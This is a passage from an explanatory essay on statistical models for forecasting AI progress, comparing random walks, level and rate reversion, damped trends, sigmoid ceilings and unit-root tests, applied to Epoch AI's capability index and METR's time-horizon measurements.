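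Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were too big. The actual squared errors were about twice the predicted ones, which means that a typical miss was about 1.4 times as large as it should have been. To account for this, Farmer and Lafond added a *moving-average term*, which carries part of each shock over into the next year's growth:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

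Here $v_t$ is the new shock and $\theta$ is the share that carries over. A shock of size $v$ eventually moves the level by $(1+\theta)v$. For the same year-to-year variability, long-range variance rises by a factor of about $(1+\theta)^2/(1+\theta^2)$. Their best value, $\theta = 0.63$, makes this factor 1.9, which is almost exactly the missing amount.

With this term, predicted and actual errors agreed closely for forecasts three to twenty years ahead. For forecasts one and two years ahead, the actual errors were somewhat larger than predicted, but within the range expected from chance. The model also passed a test that compared the spread of its forecast errors with simulated data, which it had failed badly without the term.

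Farmer and Lafond chose $\theta = 0.63$ to make the errors match, so agreement in their overall size is weak evidence for the model. Agreement at nearly every horizon is stronger evidence, because they used the same value throughout. But their estimates of $\theta$ from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, and a model with that value failed the test. The larger value may compensate for something the model leaves out. For example, some technologies may have changed drift, and the study does not model such breaks separately, so their effects end up in the errors. Farmer and Lafond could not say whether the model is correctly specified. The correction is still worth making in a forecast, whatever its cause. In the assumed AI example, it widens the three-year error from 11.8 to about 14.4 points.

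Their forecast for solar panel prices left much uncertainty, even though it used 33 years of yearly changes. They expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year after 2013, but gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window for estimating the drift from 4 yearly changes to 16, the forecast errors shrank about as much as they should if the drift were constant. If drifts had changed often, including older years would have made the forecasts worse. But this result probably looks better than it should because of how they selected technologies. They judged which ones were improving from the complete records, including the years they were forecasting, and so excluded cases where progress had stalled or reversed, such as the cost of nuclear electricity. Even among the technologies they kept, progress more than 11 years ahead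 tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although there are few data at that range.

Technologies in the sample that improved faster were also noisier, with $\sigma$ roughly three quarters of the drift. Even transistor prices, where the evidence of improvement is strongest, had a $\sigma$ of about half their drift. In the AI example, $\sigma$ is only a third of the drift. If the index had the typical ratio, $\sigma$ would be about 11 points instead of 5, and the three-year error would be about 27 points.

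*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up covering 51 products, replaced calendar time with experience, meaning the total amount of a product ever made. It again modelled yearly changes, because departures from a fixed relationship seemed to accumulate. Experience forecast costs about as well as calendar time did, even though the researchers supplied the true future production figures. For most products, cumulative production had grown at a nearly constant exponential rate, which makes the two methods practically equivalent. Similarly, while training compute grows steadily, it would add little to a forecast of AI capability based on dates. It would become useful if compute growth slowed, because the date-based forecast would continue at the old rate.

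### A historical case of shrinking improvements

A constant drift is not the only pattern in records of progress. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied record series in which each improvement tends to be smaller than the last. Speedrunning, the sport of finishing a video game as fast as possible, gave them long and reliable series, with 1,731 world records in 25 categories. If $R_n$ is the $n$th record time, the typical improvement follows

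$$\log\frac{R_n}{R_{n+1}} \approx A\,n^{\beta}$$

where $A$ is the size of the first improvement. They estimated $\beta$ at about −0.93, which makes the tenth improvement about 12% as large as the first.

They then collected 1,552 records on 435 machine learning benchmarks and fitted the same kind of curve to the 254 benchmarks with at least four results. They measured improvements in the log-odds of an error, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the error rate to the success rate, so that progress wouldn't automatically look slower as errors approached zero. The estimate of $\beta$ was about −0.57, which makes the tenth improvement about 27% as large as the first. They left the latest improvement on each benchmark out of the fit and predicted it from the earlier ones. The average error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no change and 17.3% for a curve in which improvements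 shrink exponentially. The difference between the two curves is too small to favor either. They did not test a forecast of constant improvement, which is the obvious comparison, but the estimate of $\beta$ is clearly below zero, which suggests that improvements do shrink.

A random walk with constant drift would forecast too much progress on benchmarks like these unless records came faster and faster, because with $\beta$ at −0.57, the second six improvements add only about half as much as the first six.

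The data behind this evidence end in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and include no more than 14 records for any benchmark. They also describe single benchmarks, whereas the ECI adds harder ones as models saturate the old ones. Improvement can slow on every benchmark while the index climbs steadily. Since 2024, both the ECI and the time horizon have risen faster than before. Erdil and Sevilla's result is therefore a reason not to extrapolate a single benchmark's early pace, but a much weaker reason not to extrapolate a composite index.

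They also found that improvements varied so widely around the fitted curve that one about ten times the recent size should turn up roughly once in fifty records. The error formula's 95% range assumes normally distributed shocks, which would make such leaps very rare. Farmer and Lafond looked for an excess of extreme shocks in their cost data and found little sign of one. In their simulations, extreme shocks mostly enlarged errors at short horizons, because ordinary shocks add up over many years and dilute the extreme ones. Extreme leaps therefore matter more for a forecast of next year's best model than for a forecast of the best model in 2031.

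### Does the model suit AI?

The best reason to use a random walk for AI is that developers don't unlearn what they discover. After OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reasoning models worked, other companies trained them too, and nobody had a reason to go back. The ECI jumped at that time, and the jump proved permanent, as a random walk assumes jumps are. Gains in compute last similarly, because chips stay in use for years after a company buys them.

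Permanent shocks are also a sound default assumption in economics. *Unit roots in the Nelson-Plosser data* (1996) compared forecasts of 14 yearly US series from models with and without permanent shocks, and those with permanent shocks regularly did better at both short and long horizons. But some of the noise in AI data fades. Developers learn nothing from a lucky benchmark score, and later results will not build on it. The measured series is probably a random walk plus temporary errors, which is another reason not to rely on a single record for the starting level.

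The main objection to the model is that its error formula allows for a mistaken estimate of the drift $\mu$ but assumes that $\mu$ never changes. Suppose a forecaster in September 2024 had started from the new level of 137.3 on the ECI and kept the old drift of 6 points a year. The forecast for June 2026 would have been about 148, but the actual record was 162.5. With an assumed $\sigma$ of 5 and data going back to GPT-4 in March 2023, the formula gives a standard deviation of 9.7 points for that forecast. The growth rate had more than doubled, yet the miss was only one and a half standard deviations, which the forecaster could have attributed to chance.

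A forecaster can allow for a changing drift by treating it as a random walk too. If the drift typically changes by $\omega$ each year, these changes add roughly $\omega^2 h^3/3$ to the error variance at a horizon of $h$ years. Because this term is cubic, it matters little at short horizons but dominates at long ones. In the running example, with $\omega$ at 3 points a year, the three-year error rises from 11.8 to about 15 points and the ten-year error from 31 to about 63. Farmer and Lafond mention that a varying drift could make errors grow this quickly, but they found no strong sign of it in their 53 technologies over 20 years. It is uncertain whether AI resembles those technologies, since few of them went through anything like the change of training method in 2024.

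This is hard to settle because the AI record is short. Pimpale and colleagues warn that frontier models are few by definition, and that their backtests, some covering only two months, provide little evidence about longer forecasts. They also worry that reasoning models will break the trend, which they fitted almost entirely to non-reasoning models.

After a suspected break, the forecaster also has to decide how much of the record to keep. The ECI frontier rose by about 14.4 points a year from September 2024, the start of the reasoning line, to the latest record in June 2026. Measured from the older line's value in March 2023, a period nearly twice as long, it rose by about 12 points a year. With $\sigma$ again assumed to be 5, the five-year forecast and its standard error are a gain of 72 ± 22 points using the shorter record and 60 ± 18 using the longer one. Discarding the older data guards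 against using an outdated drift but makes the estimate of the new one less certain. Here the two forecasts differ by 12 points, which is less than the standard error of either.

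## Models in which growth reverts or levels off

### Reversion to a level

In the simplest kind of level reversion each shock disappears after one year, which is too tidy for most real series. Usually part of a good year's lead survives into the next. An *autoregression around a trend line* allows for this:

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t, \qquad e_t = \rho\, e_{t-1} + n_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the distance from the line in year $t$, $n_t$ is the new shock, and $\rho$ is the share of last year's distance that carries over. The model reduces to the simplest kind if $\rho$ is 0, and to a random walk with drift if $\rho$ is 1, because the whole distance then carries over every year. The *half-life*, the time it takes for half of any distance to close, is $\ln 0.5/\ln\rho$ years. This is one year if $\rho$ is 0.5, about three years if it is 0.8 and 6.6 years if it is 0.9.

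The invented index usually gains 15 points a year and ended its fourth year 10 points above its trend line. With $\rho$ at 0.5, the lead shrinks to 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, so the index gains 10, 12.5 and 13.75 points in the next three years. It keeps rising, but by less than usual until the lead is gone.

Because old shocks count for less and less, the forecast error stops growing. Its variance after $h$ years is

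$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \rho^2 + \rho^4 + \dots + \rho^{2(h-1)}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\rho^{2h}}{1-\rho^2}$$

With $\sigma$ at 5 points and $\rho$ at 0.5, the standard deviation is 5.0 points after one year, 5.7 after three and never more than 5.8. In a random walk, future shocks alone produce an error with a standard deviation of 8.7 points after three years and 15.8 after ten.

That precision is possible only if the forecaster knows the line. If the forecaster knows $\sigma$ and $\rho$ but has to estimate the line from five yearly readings, the three-year error doubles to 11.4 points, compared with 11.5 for a random-walk forecast from the same readings. With 21 yearly readings, the error is 7.1 points assuming level reversion and 9.3 assuming a random walk. Records of frontier AI are much closer in length to five readings than to 21, so assuming level reversion shifts the centre of the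 forecast but hardly narrows its range.

It is also unclear what would return AI progress to its earlier trend after a jump. The effect of a lucky score or an early release should fade within months, but that of a real discovery would fade only if the discovery had come early and later progress stalled until the old trend caught up.

### Reversion to a rate

Rate reversion applies the same idea to growth, so that a share $\varphi$ of the excess over the long-run rate $\bar g$ survives each year. Starting from growth of $g_0$ and without new shocks, the total rise over $h$ years is

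$$h\,\bar g + (g_0 - \bar g)\left(\varphi + \varphi^2 + \dots + \varphi^h\right)$$

Suppose training compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year (0.65 orders of magnitude), and its long-run pace is the rate from before deep learning, a doubling every 20 months (0.18 orders of magnitude a year). Suppose also that $\varphi$ is 0.7, so that half of the excess growth disappears in about two years.

| Year | Growth that year, with reversion | Total growth, with reversion | Total growth if the fast rate persists | Total growth if the slow rate starts at once |
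|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 2 | 2.6-fold | 8.4-fold | 20-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 3 | 2.2-fold | 18-fold | 91-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 4 | 2.0-fold | 36-fold | 410-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 5 | 1.8-fold | 66-fold | 1,850-fold | 8-fold |

The forecast depends heavily on $\varphi$, which nobody has measured for AI. Five-year growth is about 23-fold at $\varphi$ = 0.5 and about 440-fold at $\varphi$ = 0.9. The assumed long-run rate also matters, especially in longer forecasts, because the excess growth eventually runs out. At $\varphi$ = 0.7, the excess growth adds at most a factor of 13 over the slow path, however long the forecast.

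Rate reversion doesn't make a forecast safer the way level reversion can. A shock to growth partly carries over into later years' growth, moving the level each time. With $\varphi$ at 0.7, it eventually moves the level by 3.3 times its original size. For yearly shocks of the same size, the five-year error is about twice that of a random walk, even if the forecaster knows both rates exactly.

The smooth slowdown in the table can also be an average of possible sudden slowdowns. Suppose fast growth has a 70% chance of continuing each year and otherwise drops immediately to the slow rate. Average growth in orders of magnitude is then the same as in the table, but compute has a 30% chance of growing only 8-fold in five years and a 17% chance of growing 1,850-fold. A forecaster who expects a sudden reversion at an uncertain date should therefore not treat the table's 66-fold growth as a typical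 outcome.

*METR Time Horizons* makes a rate-reversion forecast for capability, in which horizon growth slows from tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers) takes up a sizable share of developers' compute. The argument is reasonable, because a developer that spends little on one kind of training can multiply that spending much faster than its whole budget, but only until the share is large. METR's November 2026 figure was still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, but the forecast period runs through 2027.

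### Damped trends

Business forecasters have long used a harsher form of rate reversion, in which the long-run rate is zero. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, started from a standard method that keeps a running estimate of a series' level, $\ell_t$, and of its trend, $b_t$, and corrects both a little with each new observation. They added a damping factor $\varphi$:

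$$\ell_t = \alpha\, y_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1} + \varphi\, b_{t-1})$$

$$b_t = \gamma\,(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}) + (1-\gamma)\,\varphi\, b_{t-1}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly new data move the estimates. The forecast for $h$ periods ahead is $\ell_t + (\varphi + \varphi^2 + \dots + \varphi^h)\,b_t$. This is a straight line when $\varphi$ is 1, but flattens toward $\ell_t + b_t\,\varphi/(1-\varphi)$ when $\varphi$ is below 1. In the compute example, damping the whole trend at 0.7 a year would give 18-fold growth in five years and at most 33-fold growth in total.

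A forecasting method that can damp the trend was tested on 1,001 series, mostly company sales, industry sales and economic statistics. The last 6 to 18 observations of each series were held back and forecast from the earlier ones. The average error was 16.2% with optional damping and 18.1% with a straight line. Almost all of the gain came at longer range. The errors were 8.3% and 8.7% one period ahead, and 16.7% and 19.9% twelve periods ahead. *Why the damped trend works* reviews later studies and reports that damping is difficult to beat when a forecaster applies a single method to every series.

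McKenzie and Gardner, in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, later gave the method a theoretical basis in a model with a random coefficient. The survival example above shows why randomness can justify damping. A forecaster who thinks a trend may break but doesn't know when should lower the average forecast, even if the trend looks steady.

The case for damping AI trends is much weaker when the results are split by type of series. Gardner and McKenzie estimated $\varphi$ from the data. In a subset of 111 series, it was below 1, which damps the trend, for more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were erratic. It was below 1 for only about 20% of the yearly series, most of which had strong trends, and the two methods were about equally accurate on them. A rival system damped every series, and its long-range forecasts were well below the actual values where the trend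 was strong. Training compute and the ECI have risen steadily over long periods, so they look more like the strongly trending yearly series.

The usual AI extrapolation is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which multiplies by the same factor every year instead of adding the same amount, as a straight line through sales figures does. Gardner and McKenzie considered multiplying trends, which need $\varphi$ above 1 in their formula, and judged them probably too dangerous for automatic use. By the standards of sales forecasting, the usual AI extrapolation is therefore already reckless. The long record of exponential improvement in computing is a reason to use different standards, but it also means that the 1,001 series provide little evidence about how far to damp a trend in logarithms.

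### National growth rates

Economic growth is a closer comparison, since economists measure it in percentages. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, measured how well a country's growth in one decade predicts its growth in the next. For up to 142 countries, the correlation between neighbouring decades was between 0.24 and 0.36. A country that grew one percentage point faster than average in one decade would be expected to grow only about 0.3 points faster than average in the next. The correlation between growth in the 1970s and growth in the 2000s was slightly negative.

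Their main case was China, where output per person had grown by 9.7% a year from 2000 to 2010. At that pace the Chinese economy would reach \$60 trillion in 2033. Regressions on other countries' histories implied growth of 3.9% a year and an economy of about \$20 trillion. Professional forecasters expected growth to slow, but by too little. In the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 2014–2018, past growth carried over into future growth about twice as strongly as it had in historical data.

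Pritchett and Summers put the burden of proof on anyone who expects fast economic growth to last, though they say they are much more certain that it will slow than about why or when. They also found that growth tends to drop suddenly and by a lot rather than taper off. Growth was more persistent in countries growing faster than average than in the rest, with a coefficient of about 0.44.

These figures cover whole decades, but if growth follows the rate-reversion formula from year to year, a coefficient of 0.3 between decades corresponds to a yearly $\varphi$ of about 0.8, and 0.44 to about 0.87. In the compute example, those values give about 150-fold and 310-fold growth over five years. So if compute's growth rate reverted as fast as those of national economies, compute would grow more than in the table, but much less than 1,850-fold.

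Whether AI belongs in this reference class depends partly on whether a country is compared to a single developer or to the frontier. A poor country can grow at 9% by adopting methods that richer countries already use, and it slows as it catches up. An AI developer can do the same, and Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to its coming from behind. A forecaster who picks the developer with the best recent year should expect its next year to be less impressive. But the frontier series uses the best model from any developer, so one company's slowdown doesn't affect it if another takes the lead.

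Growth at the frontier of the world economy has been very steady. Pritchett and Summers show that extending Denmark's 1910 income per person at its growth rate of 1.9% a year would have predicted its 2010 income to within about 1%. They warn that this accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because Denmark was already growing near the world average and regression to the mean would have given the same answer. There is also a selection effect, since we call a country a leader because it kept growing.

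AI's frontier is growing far faster than most technologies, and there is no population of comparable frontiers from which to calculate a normal rate, so the choice of $\bar g$ is a matter of judgement. National growth rates do justify giving some weight to a large, sudden slowdown, because people single out AI partly for having grown so fast. But they provide very little evidence about the year of the slowdown or the rate to which AI's growth would revert.

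### A ceiling fitted to the time horizon

Ge and colleagues made the best-known argument that AI is about to level off. The curve with its inflection point on 6 June 2025 has the form

$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

where $h$ is a model's time horizon, $d$ its release date, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\gamma$ the ceiling. They chose the three constants that minimised the squared error in $h$. On any such curve, percentage growth falls in proportion to the room left under the ceiling, so it is down to half its early rate at the inflection point. The curve therefore implied that a slowdown in percentage growth was well under way by mid-2025.

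Their second model gives a reason for the levelling off. It splits the horizon into what a language model can do without reasoning, $b$, and what training to reason adds, $r$:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

In the version they favour, $b$ and $r$ are both sigmoids, and $r$ applies only to reasoning models. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for $b$ and 6 June 2026 for $r$. On this account, the gains from scaling up ordinary models were starting to slow just as reasoning models arrived and kept the trend going, and the gains from reasoning would soon slow too.

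They support this with a theorem about a simpler product of $k$ sigmoids, whose inflection points are a distance $\alpha \ge 2$ apart:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha)$$

Well before its inflection point, a sigmoid grows like $e^x$, and well after it the sigmoid is nearly constant. At first all $k$ factors are growing, so the product grows like $e^{kx}$. Each inflection point then removes roughly one unit from the growth rate. Between the first and the last, the product is approximately

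$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

which has a growth rate of $k - x/\alpha$. After the last inflection point $f$ stays between 1/4 and 1.

Ge and colleagues describe the middle stage as continued exponential progress with a shrinking base, but on a logarithmic chart it is a line that bends steadily downwards. The logarithm of a sigmoid never curves upwards, nor does a sum of such logarithms, so the growth rate of a product of sigmoids can fall but never rise. Growth in measured horizons sped up in 2024. The fitted model can reproduce that because its reasoning factor is $1 + \gamma_2 r$, which isn't a plain sigmoid, and because reasoning switches on only with o1-preview. The theorem doesn't cover either feature.

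The theorem does show that if every source of progress is a sigmoid and no new source appears, progress ends, but that is nearly true by definition. Ge and colleagues say openly that their model assumes a plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and that they can't tell from the data whether to expect one. They read METR's exponential as resting on an unstated assumption that such breakthroughs will keep coming, which would be hard to dispute.

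### How much the fit can show

The paper compares the curves by their mean squared error. It doesn't give a unit, but the figures make sense only in minutes, because the longest horizons in the data were two to three hours.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
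| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The single sigmoid has by far the smallest error in the table, but it is the only curve fitted to minimise that error. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, and Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks. With $\gamma_2$ close to zero, the model with two exponentials, in the last row, becomes a single exponential like METR's. It could therefore have had about the same error as METR's line, but its error is more than eight times as large. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they measured every error on the same 15 AI models they had used for fitting, which favours curves with more constants.

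Measuring errors in minutes also gives the newest models most of the weight in the fit. If a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 8 minutes instead of 4, it adds 16 to the sum of squared errors. If it misses GPT-5's 137 minutes by just 10%, it adds 188. The sigmoid could therefore be wrong by a factor of two about every model up to GPT-4 while barely increasing the total, even though those models provide most of the evidence for exponential growth. In effect, a handful of models released within about a year of one another determined the date of the inflection point. If errors are measured in logarithms instead, the factor of two counts about fifty times as much as the 10%.

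### The projections against later measurements

The single sigmoid, with a ceiling of about five hours at most, was already in doubt when it was published. The preprint, dated 9 February 2026, uses data that end with a model from November 2025. METR had added GPT-5.2 to its chart on 4 February, at about six hours judging by Lee's description of Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours as twice GPT-5.2's figure. METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February, and even the bottom of its very wide interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. METR had changed its task suite in January, but the new suite moved earlier models' horizons too little to explain a gap of this size.

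By spring the curve was wrong even under a stricter definition of success. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 4 hours at 80% reliability, close to the sigmoid's limit at 50% reliability. The ECI, which doesn't depend on human working times, shows no slowdown either. In Epoch AI's data, the record score rose from 147.5 on 10 June 2025, four days after the supposed inflection point, to 162.5 a year later. That gain of 15 points is slightly more than the usual 14.

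The two-part model needs a separate test because it was meant to follow METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flatten only afterwards. METR estimated at the time that the time horizon doubled every seven months, which, starting from GPT-5, gives about 6 hours in June 2026. Both of the model's sigmoids would then be at or past their inflection points, and each can at most double from there, so the model's limit was about 25 hours. Faisal reports that in November METR put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, or some 40 hours. The task suite changed again between the two estimates, which complicates the comparison, but METR also found a doubling time half the old one, whereas the model implied that growth would be slowing.

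The exponential also did badly. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5 would have reached only about 10 hours by November 2026, a quarter of what METR measured. Ge and colleagues mainly wanted to show that such forecasts are fragile, and they were right, though the error was in the opposite direction from the one they had in mind. The ICML 2026 version, *Position*, has a more confident subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", but its abstract keeps the modest aim and also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

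A separate analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, supports the point about fragility. It estimated model abilities and task difficulties together from METR's data, and tried four shapes for the path of ability over time (linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating). All four fitted equally well. The horizon reaches 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 on the linear path, and between July 2028 and March 2032 on the quadratic one. A saturating path is also compatible with the data if its ceiling is high enough. The 2026 measurements rule out a ceiling of five hours, and probably one of 25 hours, but not one of a few months.

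### When to expect the ceiling

Forecasters have repeatedly predicted too early that a trend would level off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives two examples besides Ge and colleagues. United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off, but the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters wrongly predicted year after year that solar installations would stop accelerating. The essay picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't establish how often such forecasts fail, but they do show that forecasters can know a trend has a limit and still be wrong for many years about when it will reach it.

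The essay also describes the airspeed record as a case where growth followed a sigmoid. The record rose through several generations of engine, each of which improved quickly and then reached its limit. It stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody wanted to pay for the next generation. This fits the product-of-sigmoids model, and people who understood the engines and the budgets could have predicted that the record would level off. In AI, such knowledge exists for chips and data centres, but hardly at all for new training methods.

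For someone with no such knowledge, the essay recommends *Lindy's law*, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its usual form, a trend that has lasted $T$ years has a chance of

$$\frac{T}{T+s}$$

of lasting at least another $s$. Dating the current era of AI from 2019 gives $T = 7$ and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. This works out as a survival chance of 7/8, or about 0.88, for the first year, compared with 0.7 in the compute example, and the chance rises as the trend ages.

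The estimated chance of a change in trend depends heavily on the starting date. The essay defines $T$ as the time since the trend last changed shape, and both the ECI and the time horizon changed shape around September 2024. By that count, the trend was 1.7 years old when the essay appeared in May 2026, which gives a 54% chance of another change within two years. That change could just as well be a further acceleration, since Lindy's law doesn't predict the direction of a change.

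## Can the data tell persistence from reversion?

Economists have long argued about whether shocks to a growing series last or fade, and they have standard tests for this. The tests check whether $\rho$, the share of a series' distance from its trend line that carries over to the next observation, is reliably below 1. If $\rho$ is exactly 1, the series is a random walk, and statisticians say it has a *unit root*. The tests can't settle the question for AI, mainly because the record is too short.

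### How the tests work

The best-known test, which the statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published in 1979, looks at how the series changes from one observation to the next:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = a + bt + \gamma\,y_{t-1} + n_t, \qquad \gamma = \rho - 1$$

The terms $a + bt$ allow for a rising trend, and $\gamma$ measures how growth differs after the series has been unusually high for its date. If the series then tends to grow less than usual, $\gamma$ is negative and the series is reverting. If $\gamma$ is zero, the series is a random walk, which is the *null hypothesis*, the assumption that stands unless the data clearly contradict it. An analyst estimates $\gamma$ by ordinary regression, divides it by its standard error, and rejects the random walk if the result is far enough below zero.

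With 25 observations, rejecting a random walk at the 5% level requires a statistic below −3.60, and the critical value is further from zero with fewer observations. In most regressions, −1.65 would be enough. The test is stricter here because a fitted trend line follows part of a random walk's movement, so even a true random walk seems to keep returning to the line and typically produces a statistic of about −2.2.

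The KPSS test, named after the initials of its four inventors, has the opposite null hypothesis, that the series reverts to a trend line. The analyst fits a line and keeps a running total $S_t$ of the misses, the gaps between the observations and the line. If shocks fade quickly, positive and negative misses soon cancel and the total stays small. In a random walk, misses of the same sign follow one another and the total grows. The statistic is

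$$\text{KPSS} = \frac{1}{T^2\,\hat\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t^2$$

where $T$ is the number of observations and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the misses, adjusted if neighbouring ones are correlated. A value above 0.146 rejects reversion at the 5% level.

A short series often passes both tests, which means it is consistent with a random walk (the first test) and with level reversion (the second). An analyst who ran only one of the tests would report a true result that is little help to a forecaster.

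### How many observations the test needs

Suppose AI capability really does revert, with $\rho$ at 0.8, and an analyst has 15 frontier models, as many as Ge and colleagues used. The standard error of the estimate is roughly $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)/T}$, so if the regression recovered the true $\rho$, the Dickey–Fuller statistic would be about

$$-\frac{1-\rho}{\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)/T}} = -\sqrt{T\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}}$$

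This comes to −1.3, nowhere near −3.6.

| True persistence $\rho$ | Half-life, in observations | Statistic with 15 observations | Observations needed to reach −3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −3.9 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −2.2 | 39 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | −1.3 | 117 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | −0.9 | 246 |

The critical value rises to about −3.45 in long series, which lowers the last two counts by a little under a tenth, but at a persistence of 0.8 the test still needs more than 100 observations. The formula also leaves out the bias from fitting a trend line. This bias would usually make real statistics from 15 observations lower than those in the table, but it would also lower a random walk's statistics, so it doesn't help distinguish a reverting series from a random walk. With so few observations, the test would detect a persistence of 0.8 hardly more often than it would wrongly reject a random walk.

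Taking readings more often doesn't help either. Twice as many readings over the same period would halve each interval, and a persistence of 0.8 would become 0.89. With 30 readings, the statistic is again −1.3. The test needs data from a longer period. The ECI has had a new record about every 53 days since the first reasoning models, and at that rate 117 records would take about 17 years.

### The tests applied to the ECI

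Epoch AI lists 13 record scores for reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and fits a straight line to them. The scores typically differ from the line by about 1.2 points. The Dickey–Fuller statistic for these differences is about −2.9, which doesn't reject a random walk. The KPSS statistic is about 0.14, just short of rejecting level reversion.

The correlation between one miss from the fitted line and the next is close to zero, which is consistent with level reversion but only weak evidence for it. Fitting a line to a pure random walk of 13 readings typically leaves a correlation of only about 0.3, and chance could easily account for the difference. The tests also assume evenly spaced readings, but the gaps between these records range from 16 to 104 days.

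Measurement error makes the result even harder to interpret. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, although neighbouring models probably share much of that error. An error specific to one score does not persist in later scores, so the measured scores would seem to return to their trend line even if capability itself were a random walk. The problem is worse for time horizons. METR puts the usual error at a factor of about two in either direction, and more for recent models, though somewhat less when comparing one model with another. A factor of two is one doubling, or about four months of progress at the recent pace.

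A later score doesn't distinguish persistence from reversion either. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in mid-September 2026. Claude Fable 5 had been half a point above the line in June. A random-walk forecast, which treats that lead as permanent, would be about 166.3 for mid-September, while a forecast in which the lead faded completely would be 165.8, the value on the line. The published score is rounded to a whole number, so it fits both forecasts.

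### An ignored break looks like persistence

More data would not solve the problem if the trend itself has changed. In 1982 the economists Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 yearly series on the US economy, including output, prices and wages, some going back to 1860. They could reject the random walk for only one, the unemployment rate. This seemed to imply that most shocks to the economy were permanent.

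Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that a series that reverts to a trend line can produce the same result if the line has broken once. A standard test that ignores the break can't reject the random walk, even with unlimited data. Perron repeated the tests on the Nelson–Plosser series, allowing for a drop in level at the crash of 1929, and on quarterly post-war output, allowing for slower growth after 1973. The tests then rejected the random walk for most of the series. On this account, only rare, large shocks to the economy have lasting effects.

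Suppose an index with no shocks rises by 8 points a year for two years and then by 16 points a year for two more. A straight line fitted to the 17 quarterly readings is about 4 points too low at both ends and 4 points too high in the middle. The errors change sign only twice, and the correlation between neighbouring errors is about 0.8. An analyst who didn't notice the bend would conclude that shocks fade slowly or never fade. More frequent readings would only bring the correlation closer to 1.

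Allowing for a break makes a random walk harder to reject. The critical value is about −4.2 for a test with a bend and a jump at a known date in the middle of the series. It is about −5.1 for a test that searches for the date, because a line that can bend wherever it fits best follows a random walk more closely. With a persistence of 0.8, reaching those values would take about 160 and 230 observations respectively. The difference mattered for Perron's conclusion, because Perron chose 1929 and 1973 knowing what had happened. When other econometricians let the data choose the dates, the case against the random walk weakened for several of the series.

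Even if Perron was right about the past, a forecaster may do better with a random walk. *Unit roots in the Nelson-Plosser data* found that models with permanent shocks gave better forecasts on the same series. The two findings are compatible because Perron's trend lines include breaks that nobody could have forecast.

Perron's problem applies to AI, because the trends in both the ECI and the time horizon appear to have changed in 2024. The calculation on the 13 ECI records avoids that break by starting just after it, but this leaves less than two years of data.

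### The evidence for a break in 2024

Four estimates of the change agree fairly well.

| Series and method | Growth before | Growth after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, one line with a bend in April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| *Rosetta Stone* capability scale, one line with a bend in April 2024 | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
| METR's time horizon, faster from 2024 | doubling in 7 months | doubling in about 4 months | 1.75 |
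| ECI, separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.2 |

The first estimate comes from Epoch AI, which extended the index back to December 2021 and found 17 record-setting models up to late 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and for each one fitted two lines that had to meet on that date. The best date was 8 April 2024. The bend removes about two fifths of the squared error left by a single line. After a penalty for the extra parameters, the data are 5.7 times as probable with the bend as without it (a Bayes factor of 5.7), which is moderate evidence. Epoch AI also refitted the lines to 2,000 random resamples of the records, which gave 90% ranges of 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

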